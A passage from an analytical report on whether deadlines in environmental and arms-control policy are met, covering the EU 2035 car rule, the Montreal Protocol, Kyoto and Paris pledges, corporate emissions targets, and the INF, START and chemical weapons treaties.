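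Researchers looking for effects before there were any sales turned to patents. Burke, Kurani and Kenney (2000), in *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate*, listed patents first among nine side benefits, and Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, added prototypes as a second early sign. But a carmaker might file patents and show prototypes to please a regulator while lobbying to kill the rule, so Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, tracked patents, sales and political activity together from 1990 to 2013.

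The most careful patent evidence concerns fuel-economy and greenhouse gas standards rather than the Californian dates. Rozendaal and Vollebergh's *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* followed individual firms' patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that these standards consistently drove patenting in electric and hydrogen vehicles. This supports the idea that binding standards redirect research, but it is not evidence that the Californian dates did so, because they were mostly gone by the time the data begin.

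California helped electric carmakers more directly by giving credits for zero-emission sales, which carmakers with a surplus could sell to those that fell short. Tesla made its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in the first quarter of 2013, and would have made a loss without the $68 million it earned from selling these credits. But the batteries in its cars came out of two decades of work on laptops and camcorders, for which California's regulators were not responsible. In 2021 the State Auditor complained that the Board "has not done enough to measure" what each of its transport programmes achieved, and the Board then hired university researchers to look into it (Legal Planet, *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution*, 2023).

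### The EU's 2035 rule

The European Union's version started from a much better position. In 2023 the EU agreed that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide from the exhaust. About one in seven new cars sold in the EU that year was fully electric. The rule therefore requires carmakers to sell more of an existing product, which should make c easier to estimate, and gives them twelve years to do so. They also face a fine of €95 per car for every gram per kilometre over their limit.

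Efforts to loosen the rule began long before it was due to take effect. In December 2025, after pressure from Germany, Italy and the car industry, the European Commission proposed a 90% cut instead. Carmakers would have to make up for the remaining 10% through low-carbon steel made in the EU, e-fuels or biofuels. In October 2026, France and Germany agreed to keep the 90% target but remove the duty to compensate, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026). The German carmakers' association still thought this fell short.

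By early December 2026 nothing was final. The European Parliament's environment committee had voted 48 to 30 for an 87.5% cut, with steel credits worth up to a further 7.5 points, and The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) said the full Parliament was expected to vote that month. Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) described plans among the governments to drop the compensation, as France and Germany wanted. Ireland, which held the rotating presidency, had circulated a draft with a 90% cut, an allowance for 4% of vehicles to run only on sustainable fuels, extra credit for electric cars made in Europe, and more time to meet key targets. Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that member states'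 ambassadors would discuss the draft on 9 December, before talks with the Parliament could begin.

If a version of this passes, the 2035 date will stay but the goal will be smaller. A tally of dates alone would not show the change. German lobbyists argued that carmakers needed more time because of Chinese competition and American tariffs, neither of which has much to do with whether a company can build an electric car.

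### The Montreal Protocol

Until the 1990s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that these gases would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

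Its first schedule was cautious. Industrial countries were to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and to half from 1998. Meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 brought the dates forward and added more chemicals.

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Half by 1998 | None from 2000 | None from 1996 |
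| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | No growth after 1992 | None from 2000 | None from 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | None from 2000 | None from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | No limit | None from 2005 | None from 1996 |

The treaty made it easy to tighten deadlines for chemicals already on its list. The parties could bring a date forward at one of their regular meetings. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for enough of the world's use could decide. The new date bound every party six months after official notice, including any that had voted against it, and no parliament had to ratify it. Adding a new chemical did require an amendment and ratification. The parties have settled date changes by consensus, but a government that hoped to hold out knew it could be outvoted.

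The parties to the Montreal Protocol also had good information about when to tighten its limits. The treaty requires expert panels to review the science and the technology at least every four years. Many members of the technical panel were engineers from companies that used the chemicals, so they heard early when somebody had solved a problem. In 1989 the panel concluded that the world could end at least 95% of its CFC use by 2000, and the London meeting followed a year later. The American car law, by contrast, had no built-in way to change a date except to postpone it.

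Other parts of the treaty penalized countries that did not join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from those countries, and later bans covered CFC exports to them and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to sign in order to attract CFC factories would have had few customers for their output. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund through which richer countries paid the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. In terms of the p × F test, the trade rules made the penalty nearly automatic and the fund reduced c.

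The parties could exempt a use that was necessary for health or safety and had no substitute. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which kept using CFCs for more than a decade after 1996. But the parties approved the quantities year by year and never extended the exemption to refrigerators.

World use of CFCs fell from more than a million tonnes in 1986 to close to zero by 2010, according to figures that governments report under the treaty. Use of all the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls has fallen by about 99%. Industrial countries mostly met the 1994 and 1996 dates, and poorer countries mostly met theirs in 2010. The main exception was Russia, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late, after foreign donors had paid to close its plants.

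The ozone phase-outs had other problems. Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills soil pests, in 2005. The United States obtained an exemption that year for over a third of its former use, mostly for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and took about another decade to phase it out. In 2018 scientists found new emissions of a banned CFC and traced much of them to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

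### Were the substitutes already close?

The usual objection to the ozone story is that the chemical industry had replacements almost ready, so the dates cost little and achieved little. That would make Montreal an easy piece of music in Downs and colleagues' orchestra analogy. The objection has some merit. Hydrocarbon gases were already a cheap replacement in spray cans, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs brought in only about 2% of revenue at Du Pont, the largest producer. In March 1988, more than a year before the first limit applied, Du Pont announced that it would leave the business. A scientific panel had just reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were roughly what governments would have chosen without a treaty.

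The objection that substitutes already existed is much weaker for refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics. Chemists had known for decades about the compound that later replaced CFCs in car air conditioning, but nobody had built a full-scale plant, completed the safety tests or found a lubricant that worked with it. Du Pont had worked on substitutes in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if the market or the law gave it a reason. Commercial production began within about four years of the 1987 signing. The economist Eugenie Dugoua found that patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes rose sharply after 1987 compared with those on similar chemicals, which is hard to reconcile with the substitutes having been ready beforehand.

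World production of the main CFCs had been growing again in the years before the Montreal Protocol, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted further growth. A US tax on CFCs from 1990 and the alarming discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole also encouraged cuts, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of the treaty's deadlines.

The dates set in 1987 probably had a large effect on research, although they required only half the reduction that the 1992 dates did. The much stricter 1992 dates were less of a gamble than the 90% cut that Congress demanded in 1970, because the panels had already reported that the replacements worked. The treaty's negotiators did not have to guess in 1987 what engineers could do by 1996.

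## Self-set pledges: emissions targets

Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority of governments could tighten a date for everyone. With most promises to cut greenhouse gases, each government or company instead picks its own target and year, reports on its own progress, and faces little except bad publicity if it misses. The expected penalty, p × F, is therefore close to zero. The party also controls c, because it can promise something it expects to happen anyway. If it later finds it promised too much, it can leave the agreement, change the target or stop mentioning it.

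Governments accepted self-set targets because the alternative was often no agreement. A country that would refuse an imposed limit may still volunteer one, and supporters hope that publishing everyone's plans will embarrass governments into promising more each time. The 2015 Paris Agreement rests on that hope. The earlier Kyoto Protocol was stricter on paper.

### Kyoto and the Soviet collapse

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave 38 industrial and formerly communist countries legal limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012. Together, the limits added up to about 5% less than 1990 emissions. But each government had negotiated its own limit (Australia's allowed an 8% increase), and any country could leave with a year's notice. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by not taking on a limit for that period.

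The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. The other 36 countries had promised a combined 4% cut in emissions and achieved 24%, according to Morel and Shishlov (2014) in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final data and found that nine of the 36 had exceeded their limits domestically. All nine could cover the excess with allowances or credits from elsewhere, so all 36 complied. The hit rate is therefore 100% among the countries that stayed in, 95% if the United States and Canada count as misses, and 71% if countries also had to stay under their limits without outside help.

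Most of the emissions cut under the Kyoto Protocol had happened before the treaty existed. Heavy industry in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union collapsed in the early 1990s, but the negotiators still set those countries' targets relative to emissions in about 1990. That left them with a large surplus of allowances, which critics called "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues estimate that the 36 countries beat their combined limit by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, of which hot air accounted for 2.2 billion. The negotiators knew about the surplus and had expected the United States to buy much of it. With the United States out and the commitment period not yet begun, the IPCC predicted in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) that the group would probably meet its target with "virtually no effort".

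The other members did more than rely on this surplus. Morel and Shishlov recalculated the target using 1997 emissions as the baseline for the formerly communist countries. The 36 countries would then have had to cut emissions by 22.5%, and they would have missed that target by only 32 million tonnes a year, before any credit for forests. But the financial crisis helped a great deal, since the developed world's yearly emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. Imports helped too, because the treaty counted only emissions within each country's borders. Between 1990 and 2011, there was a 5.9% rise in the carbon dioxide released to make the goods and services consumed in the members that had never been communist.

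A country that took its limit seriously but couldn't meet it at home could buy allowances and credits from abroad, as Japan did. Japan had promised to cut emissions to 6% below 1990 levels and saw early that it would fall short. By the end of 2013 it had bought spare allowances for 226 million tonnes from other countries and credits for 172 million tonnes from projects abroad. Some sellers, including the Czech Republic and Ukraine, agreed to spend the money on cutting their own emissions.

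Canada had also promised to cut emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, and it ended up 728 million tonnes short over the five years. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. In his statement, which Maclean's printed in *Canada out of Kyoto*, he said staying in would cost $14 billion in payments to other countries. Morel and Shishlov calculated that this implied a price of about $20 a tonne. By 2014 credits were selling for around 10 cents, which would have cut the bill to $70 million to $80 million. Credits still cost several dollars when Kent spoke, so his figure was closer to the market price then. But Canada had until 2015 to meet its obligation, and it left without testing the market. Kent added that the government had been saying since 2006 that it would not implement the treaty. The treaty's rules imposed no penalty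 on Canada for leaving.

### The pledges for 2020

The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but it ended in a short political accord under which governments submitted their own targets for 2020. Many submitted two, a firm target and a more ambitious one that depended on aid or on action by others. De Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, converted the pledges to a common scale and found that the firm targets added up to a cut of about 4% from 2010 levels, and the conditional ones to about 10%.

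*Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* (2024) checked the results for 34 countries. Twelve missed their targets, and seven met theirs at home while their imports pushed up emissions elsewhere. The other fifteen, including Germany, Britain and the United States, met theirs without such an increase. The success rate is 65% if the seven are counted as successes and 44% if they are not.

Easy targets account for many of the successes. De Silva and Tenreyro found that 21 countries had reached their 2020 targets by 2018, while 35 had not. The vast majority of the 21 had promised only to limit how much their emissions grew after 2010. Japan is a success in de Silva and Tenreyro's count but a failure in the later study, probably because the two used different promises. Japan first offered to cut emissions to 25% below 1990 levels, on condition that other big emitters also acted. After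 the Fukushima nuclear accident, it replaced that with a target of 3.8% below 2005 levels, which it easily beat.

Some countries met their 2020 targets because of the pandemic. The United States had pledged to cut its emissions to 17% below their 2005 level. They were about 13% below in 2019 and about 20% below in 2020, when people stayed home and planes were grounded, and they rose again in 2021. Without the pandemic, the United States would almost certainly have missed its target, but a list of targets and outcomes would not show this.

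The European Union pledged to cut its emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020. It would have met this target without the pandemic, since emissions were already about 24% below 1990 levels in 2019, and they were 31% below in 2020. The pledge also had stronger backing than most signatories' because the EU had made it law, with a cap on emissions from power stations and factories and a binding limit for each member state on the rest. The 1990 baseline made the target easier to meet, however, because industry collapsed soon afterward in much of the eastern half of today's EU. The EU came much closer to missing its companion target for saving energy. In 2019 it used about 3% more primary energy than its 2020 target allowed, and then the lockdowns cut its use to about 6% below that level.

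### The $100 billion a year

Rich countries made a second promise at Copenhagen, to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries deal with climate change. According to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that keeps the main tally, they raised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so they met the target two years late. Governments meeting in Antalya in November 2026 drafted a statement, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which welcomed that the total had passed $100 billion in 2022, 2023 and 2024 "by a growing margin".

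Rich countries made the promise jointly, and no country owed a particular share. When the total came up $17 billion short in 2020, every donor could blame the others. There was also no agreement on what counted. Most of the money was loans, which the OECD counts at full value even though borrowers have to repay them. Oxfam, a charity that prefers to count only grants and the subsidised part of loans, put the true value of the 2020 total at less than a third of the official figure.

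It is hard to say whether the date raised any money. Donors probably relabelled some existing aid, and climate finance had been growing since the OECD's count began in 2013. The shortfall did at least attract steady attention. By 2021 the donors had published a plan in which they admitted they would be late and forecast that they would meet the target in 2023. They met it in 2022. Few governments that missed an emissions target have published a comparable plan.

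### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set an emissions target for 2050 and required the government to set interim carbon budgets, each of which caps total emissions over five years. Ministers normally set a budget about twelve years before it starts. The Climate Change Committee, a body of independent experts, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course. The government must respond to these reports.

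| Period | Cap (million tonnes) | Emissions counted against it (million tonnes) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

Britain has met all three carbon budgets that have ended, but the caps were not very tight. The Climate Change Committee attributed much of the surplus to the recession, accounting changes and, later, the pandemic. It advised ministers against carrying the surplus forward, which would have made later budgets easier to meet. Coal's share of electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to zero in 2024. Ministers sped up this decline with a carbon tax, which they might have introduced even without the budgets.

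The Act's main contribution may be letting people object before a budget period ends. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts Britain needed for its 2030 target. Campaigners took the government to court over the quality of its plans and won twice, in 2022 and 2024, and ministers had to write new ones. So p is above zero, although the penalty is only more paperwork and some embarrassment. Parliament can also repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the Conservatives, who had supported it in 2008, promised to do so.

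### Plans that arrive late

Under the Paris Agreement, each country is meant to submit a national climate plan every five years, with each plan going further than the last. Governments choose what goes in the plan, but they must submit one by a set date. *Countries missing deadlines to submit climate plans more than half the time* (2023), from the London research institute IIED, compared submissions with five UN deadlines and found that countries had missed them 59% of the time.

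| Deadline | Plans due | Submitted on time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Paris summit, 2015 | 194 | 146 | 75% |
| End of 2020 | 191 | 73 | 38% |
| First extension, 2021 | 118 | 38 | 32% |
| Second extension, 2021 | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| End of 2022 | 192 | 34 | 18% |

The two extensions inflate the figure slightly, because a country that missed the end of 2020 could miss the same plan three times. Without them the share is 56%. But the table's first deadline for the 2020 round, the end of that year, is lenient. Paris signatories were due to submit at least nine months before that year's summit, which meant February 2020, and only five did, according to *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (Dunne, 2025). However, 141 of the 191 had sent something by the second extension in 2021.

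The next round, with targets for 2035, was due on 10 February 2025. Published counts of how many countries were on time range from 10 to 15, mainly because reporters counted at different hours. The deadline ran until 11:59 p.m. in Germany, where the UN climate office is (Associated Press, *Most nations miss deadline for plans to fight climate change*). Dawn's *Almost all nations miss UN deadline for new climate targets* (2025) gave 10, but it was posted shortly before 1 p.m. German time. Argus Media's *Most nations miss NDC deadline, while ambition varies* (2025) gave 12 later that day. Dunne's article first gave 10 and was updated to 13 in the evening. IIED's *Only 13 countries submitted 2035 climate targets on time* (2025) named the same 13 the next morning. That is the best figure, and it is 7% of the 195 parties. Down To Earth's *Only 11% countries have announced updated climate targets*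 (2025) later gave 15 without naming them, and may have included a couple of plans submitted just after the deadline.

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said beforehand that countries could take longer to write good plans but that he needed them by September. Most missed that date too. The UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) drew on 64 plans covering about 30% of the world's emissions, too few to support conclusions about the whole world. According to the UNFCCC, another 49 parties filed by 9 November, including the EU and its 27 members, which submitted one joint plan. The typical party was therefore about nine months late.

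| Date | Parties with a new plan |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The year-end figure comes from the UNDP, the UN's development agency, and the last two come from drafts of the Antalya statement. The latest tally, 167, is about 86% of the parties. It appears in a UNFCCC text that the summit never adopted because governments disagreed over a reference to fossil fuels. A committee is supposed to look into missing plans, but it cannot punish anyone. According to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026), twelve countries did not answer the committee's repeated questions, and it invited them to its next meeting.

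Governments submitted their plans late, and the extra time did not make the plans stronger. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) found that the new targets imply no faster yearly cuts than the old ones for 2030. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from Climate Action Tracker, a research group that grades national policies, projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. In October 2026 the UN estimated that the pledges would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The pledges are weak partly because the United States, which had filed on time under President Biden, then left the agreement.

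The plans are hard to compare because governments don't have to use the same baseline, cover the same gases or even give a number. In Antalya, the EU, Britain and many small island states wanted future plans to be quantifiable and comparable. India, Egypt and others replied that the agreement leaves the content to each country, according to *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026). Governments postponed the question, as they had in 2024.

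### Did signing change anything?

De Silva and Tenreyro estimated the effect of these agreements using data on 186 countries from 1970 to 2018. They tested whether a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were lower after it signed than would be expected from its income, its population and the share of its people living in cities. They also controlled for fixed differences between countries and for anything that affected the whole world in a given year, such as an oil shock. A country counts as a signatory in their calculation starting one year after the agreement begins.

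Because countries that sign may differ from those that don't, the researchers first estimated how likely each country was to sign, given its income, population, urban share and recent emissions. They then gave extra weight to signatories that had seemed unlikely to sign and to non-signatories that had seemed likely to, to make the two groups more similar.

They found that signing Kyoto was associated with emissions 34% lower than those of comparable countries, and signing Copenhagen with emissions 14% lower. Having a numerical target was associated with a further reduction of about 10%. The last result comes mostly from Copenhagen, where more than 40% of signatories set no numerical target, whereas every country with a Kyoto limit had one. They found no effect for Paris, but their data cover only two years after it came into force.

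A 34% effect looks odd beside targets that required so little. De Silva and Tenreyro explain that signatories did not cut very much, while emissions elsewhere rose steeply. Between 2005 and 2012, emissions fell by about 8% on average in countries with Kyoto limits and rose by about 18% in the others. But most of the others were developing countries that had never been asked to accept a limit under the treaty, including China during its industrial boom. Weighting by income and population can only partly correct for that. The Soviet collapse may also have affected the estimate, which compares emissions after 2005 with those in all earlier years, including the years before the factories closed.

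Some of the paper's own checks give reasons for caution. Emissions in the Kyoto countries were already lower in the year before the treaty took effect. De Silva and Tenreyro attribute this to governments acting early, since they had agreed the limits in 1997, but it could also mean that those countries were on a different path all along. When they estimated the effects year by year, using a method meant to correct for countries signing because their emissions were already low, the Kyoto effect remained but the Copenhagen effect was no longer statistically significant. The comparison of countries with and without numerical targets has a similar weakness, since a government that already expects its emissions to fall will be more willing to publish a target.

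The sample also ends two years before the Copenhagen targets fell due, so it does not cover the pandemic or any last-minute effort to meet them. In a version issued in January 2026, de Silva and Tenreyro (2026) still report no visible effect from Paris. They estimate that emissions are 19% lower with a national carbon tax and 27% lower with a national market in emission permits, which is similar to their estimates for the treaties. Some of the apparent effect of a pledge may come from a tax or permit market that signatories were more likely to have.

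### A pledge game in Singapore

A laboratory experiment avoids the baseline problem because the experimenter decides who can make pledges. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, recruited 371 people from the National University of Singapore's volunteer pool and put them in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, every player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points per unit, unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The chance of a disaster was the group's total production divided by 100, then squared, so if a group produced 60 units, each player faced a 36% risk.

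A player gets all the benefit of an extra unit but shares the added risk with two others. Selfish players should therefore settle at 25.8 units each, with a disaster risk of 60%. They would all earn more on average at 19.2 units each, with a risk of 33%.

After three rounds, some groups began making pledges. Every three rounds, each player proposed a personal ceiling, the group voted on the ceilings as a set, and each player then decided whether to join. Some groups also had automatic fines of 8 points for each unit over the ceiling. In others, players rated one another, and the player with the best reputation at the end had a tree planted in their name.

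| Group | Joined | Kept their pledge | Pledged less than they had been producing | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Pledges | 85% | 90% | 33% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 98% | 19% | 24.0 |
| Pledges and ratings | 89% | 94% | 16% | 23.5 |
| Pledges, fines and ratings | 67% | 96% | 13% | 23.6 |

People kept at least 90% of their pledges, but the pledges had no measurable effect. The average pledged ceiling was above 25 units, which was more than people produced without pledges. Fines led people to keep their pledges more often, but fewer people pledged a cut. Downs and colleagues described the same problem in treaties, but here, unusually, the baseline is known. People can avoid any penalty for breaking a pledge if they choose what to pledge and whether to pledge at all.

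The game lasted about half an hour, players earned less than 11 Singapore dollars on average, and none had to answer to voters or a domestic lobby. Governments can also learn from one another's plans in ways that three strangers in the game could not. But the game casts doubt on the idea that adding fines would fix a voluntary system, because the fines in Singapore were automatic and still achieved nothing.

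### Company targets that vanished

Companies have set thousands of emissions targets, and 2020 was the first year in which enough of them came due for researchers to study the outcomes. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 1,041 firms that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, which collects environmental data from companies. They included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

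Of the 1,041 firms, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) failed, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target before giving a result. Among firms that reported an outcome the hit rate is 88%, and someone reading company reports would probably get that impression. Jiang and colleagues could work out what had happened to the unreported targets that were set in tonnes, and 63% of them would have been missed. Some firms had replaced a 2020 target with a tougher one with a later date, so not all were trying to hide a failure. Only 15% of the 320 firms stopped reporting in 2020, so the pandemic was not the main reason.

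The failures drew little attention. Twelve firms issued press releases about their 2020 results, and all twelve had met their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms, and only 26 of those reports admitted the miss. The media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three firms had already admitted them in their reports. Failure had no significant effect on share prices, on the tone of media coverage, on shareholders' environmental proposals or, for failed firms as a whole, on rating agencies' environmental scores. Announcing the targets years earlier had improved both the tone of coverage and the scores.

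In terms of p × F, the firms had received the reward in advance and faced no penalty later. The few cases that got attention suggest that publicity can hurt firms. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by about 4% and 6% relative to the market around the news, and shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both firms the following year. Two companies are too few to prove anything, and if the pattern is real, it punishes the firms that were honest. Stricter rules did not obviously help. Firms in countries with compulsory environmental reporting or a carbon price were less likely to meet their targets, mostly because more of those targets disappeared.

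The figures rely on what firms told CDP, and firms that set targets for 2020 were larger and had better environmental records than other firms reporting to it. The newer targets may well do worse. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that set targets later tended to have poorer environmental records, and suggested that some had noticed that nobody checks. By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had a target. One of the best-known targets is Microsoft's promise, made in January 2020, to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. By its 2024 financial year, its emissions were 23% higher than in 2020, largely because it was building data centres.

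Jiang and colleagues propose that companies announce their emissions results on a fixed day, as they do their profits, so that reporters and investors know when to look. A firm that announced nothing that day would be much easier to spot than one that left the results out of its next report.

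## Counted weapons and treaty clocks: nuclear and chemical arms control

Under the nuclear treaties of the late Cold War, each side gave the other a list of its weapons and sent inspectors to watch the other side destroy its weapons, whereas a company can usually stop reporting on its emissions target without anyone noticing. The dates in those treaties have a very good record of being met. Chemical weapons had a similar system of counting and inspection, yet no country had destroyed its declared stockpile by the original date. Other arms control goals have no date, and some treaties set a date on which their limits end.

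### Missiles destroyed on schedule

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. The two countries had 18 months to destroy the missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest.

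Under the treaty's text (Reagan Library, 1987), each side first listed the missiles, launchers and support sites it possessed on 1 November 1987. It had to update the list within 30 days of the treaty taking effect and every six months after that. Inspectors spent the first 90 days checking the lists at 31 American and 133 Soviet facilities, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

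An inspection agency history on the Federation of American Scientists website describes a fixed routine for destroying the missiles. The owner gave 30 days' notice of the place and starting date, and could not begin until the other side's inspectors had arrived. The Americans burned out their rocket motors on test stands, while the Soviets mostly blew their missiles up. In the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 that way.

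The treaty also set an interim milestone at 29 months. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads and its American counterpart carried one, so one side might have gained a temporary advantage as the numbers fell. By the milestone, neither side could keep deployed launchers for more than 171 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20 launchers.

The Soviet Union destroyed its last shorter-range missile on 27 October 1989, a month early. It blew up the last SS-20s on 12 May 1991 and destroyed the last launchers on 28 May, three days before the final date. In total, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846.

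Neither government had to invent anything to meet these dates, and each could see whether the other was on schedule. A side that fell behind would have given the other a reason to stop, so the penalty for lateness didn't depend on a court or a regulator. The treaty also let each side remove the nuclear warhead from a missile before destroying it, which made complying easier. Without a treaty, both countries would almost certainly have kept many of these missiles, which they had spent the previous decade deploying. Nobody knows whether they would have finished later if the treaty had allowed five years.

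The INF Treaty's ban had no end date. It lasted until 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it was leaving because of Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

### Falling ceilings on long-range weapons

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at each other. Its ceilings fell in three steps over seven years. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed the treaty's start until December 1994, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had inherited some of the weapons and had to join.

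| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Ceiling from December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Ceiling from December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| United States, December 1994 | 1,838 | 8,824 |
| United States, December 2001 | 1,238 | 5,949 |
| Former Soviet Union, December 1994 | 1,956 | 9,568 |
| Former Soviet Union, December 2001 | 1,140 | 5,520 |

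The holdings come from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001), and the final Soviet figures are projections. Both sides met the treaty's final deadline. The first interim milestone required no cuts from the United States, which was already below it when the treaty took effect. By 1996 the United States had made 99% of the required cut in missiles and bombers and the former Soviet states 82%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. The final warhead ceiling seems to have mattered more, since the United States ended only 51 warheads under it. Russia might have shrunk its arsenal without the treaty because it could not afford the upkeep, and the United States paid for some of the dismantling.

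START I limited the warheads on deployed weapons but did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* reported estimates that the United States was holding more than 5,000 warheads in reserve and that Russia had stockpiled more than 13,000.

In the next treaties, the effect of a deadline depended on the rest of the agreement. START II would have cut each side to 3,500 warheads by 2003, a deadline later moved to 2007, but it never took effect, largely because of a dispute over American missile defences. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for 31 December 2012, but it was due to expire that same day, so the limit would have applied for only one day. New START replaced it in February 2011 and gave the two countries seven years to get down to 1,550.

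Russia was already under New START's warhead limit when the treaty took effect, with 1,537 deployed warheads compared with 1,800 for the United States (The Moscow Times, 2011). Russia's count rose to almost 1,800 in 2016, while it was replacing old missiles with new ones, and fell to 1,444 by the due date. Russia exceeded the limit while it was still allowed to and came back under it on time, which suggests that the date did constrain it.

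### Nerve gas, years late

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy every chemical weapon they declared. They had to destroy 1% within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction, a safeguard that the treaty on biological weapons lacks. A country could ask for extra time, but no extension could run past 29 April 2012.

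According to Walker (2021), *In Search of a Chemical Weapons-Free World*, the United States declared 28,600 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000, together about 95% of the declared total. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, was the first country to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2007, more than two months late. South Korea and India followed within two years.

By April 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90% of its chemical weapons stockpile and Russia a little over 60%. Both governments blamed the delays on the size of their stockpiles and the resulting complications, according to IDSA (2023), an Indian defence institute. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes in total since 1997.

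| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| INF, shorter-range missiles | November 1989 | Met, a month early |
| INF, all missiles | May 1991 | Met, three days early |
| START I, final ceilings | December 2001 | Met |
| START II ceilings | 2003, then 2007 | Replaced with a later date, then dropped |
| Moscow Treaty ceiling | December 2012 | Overtaken by New START |
| New START ceilings | February 2018 | Met |
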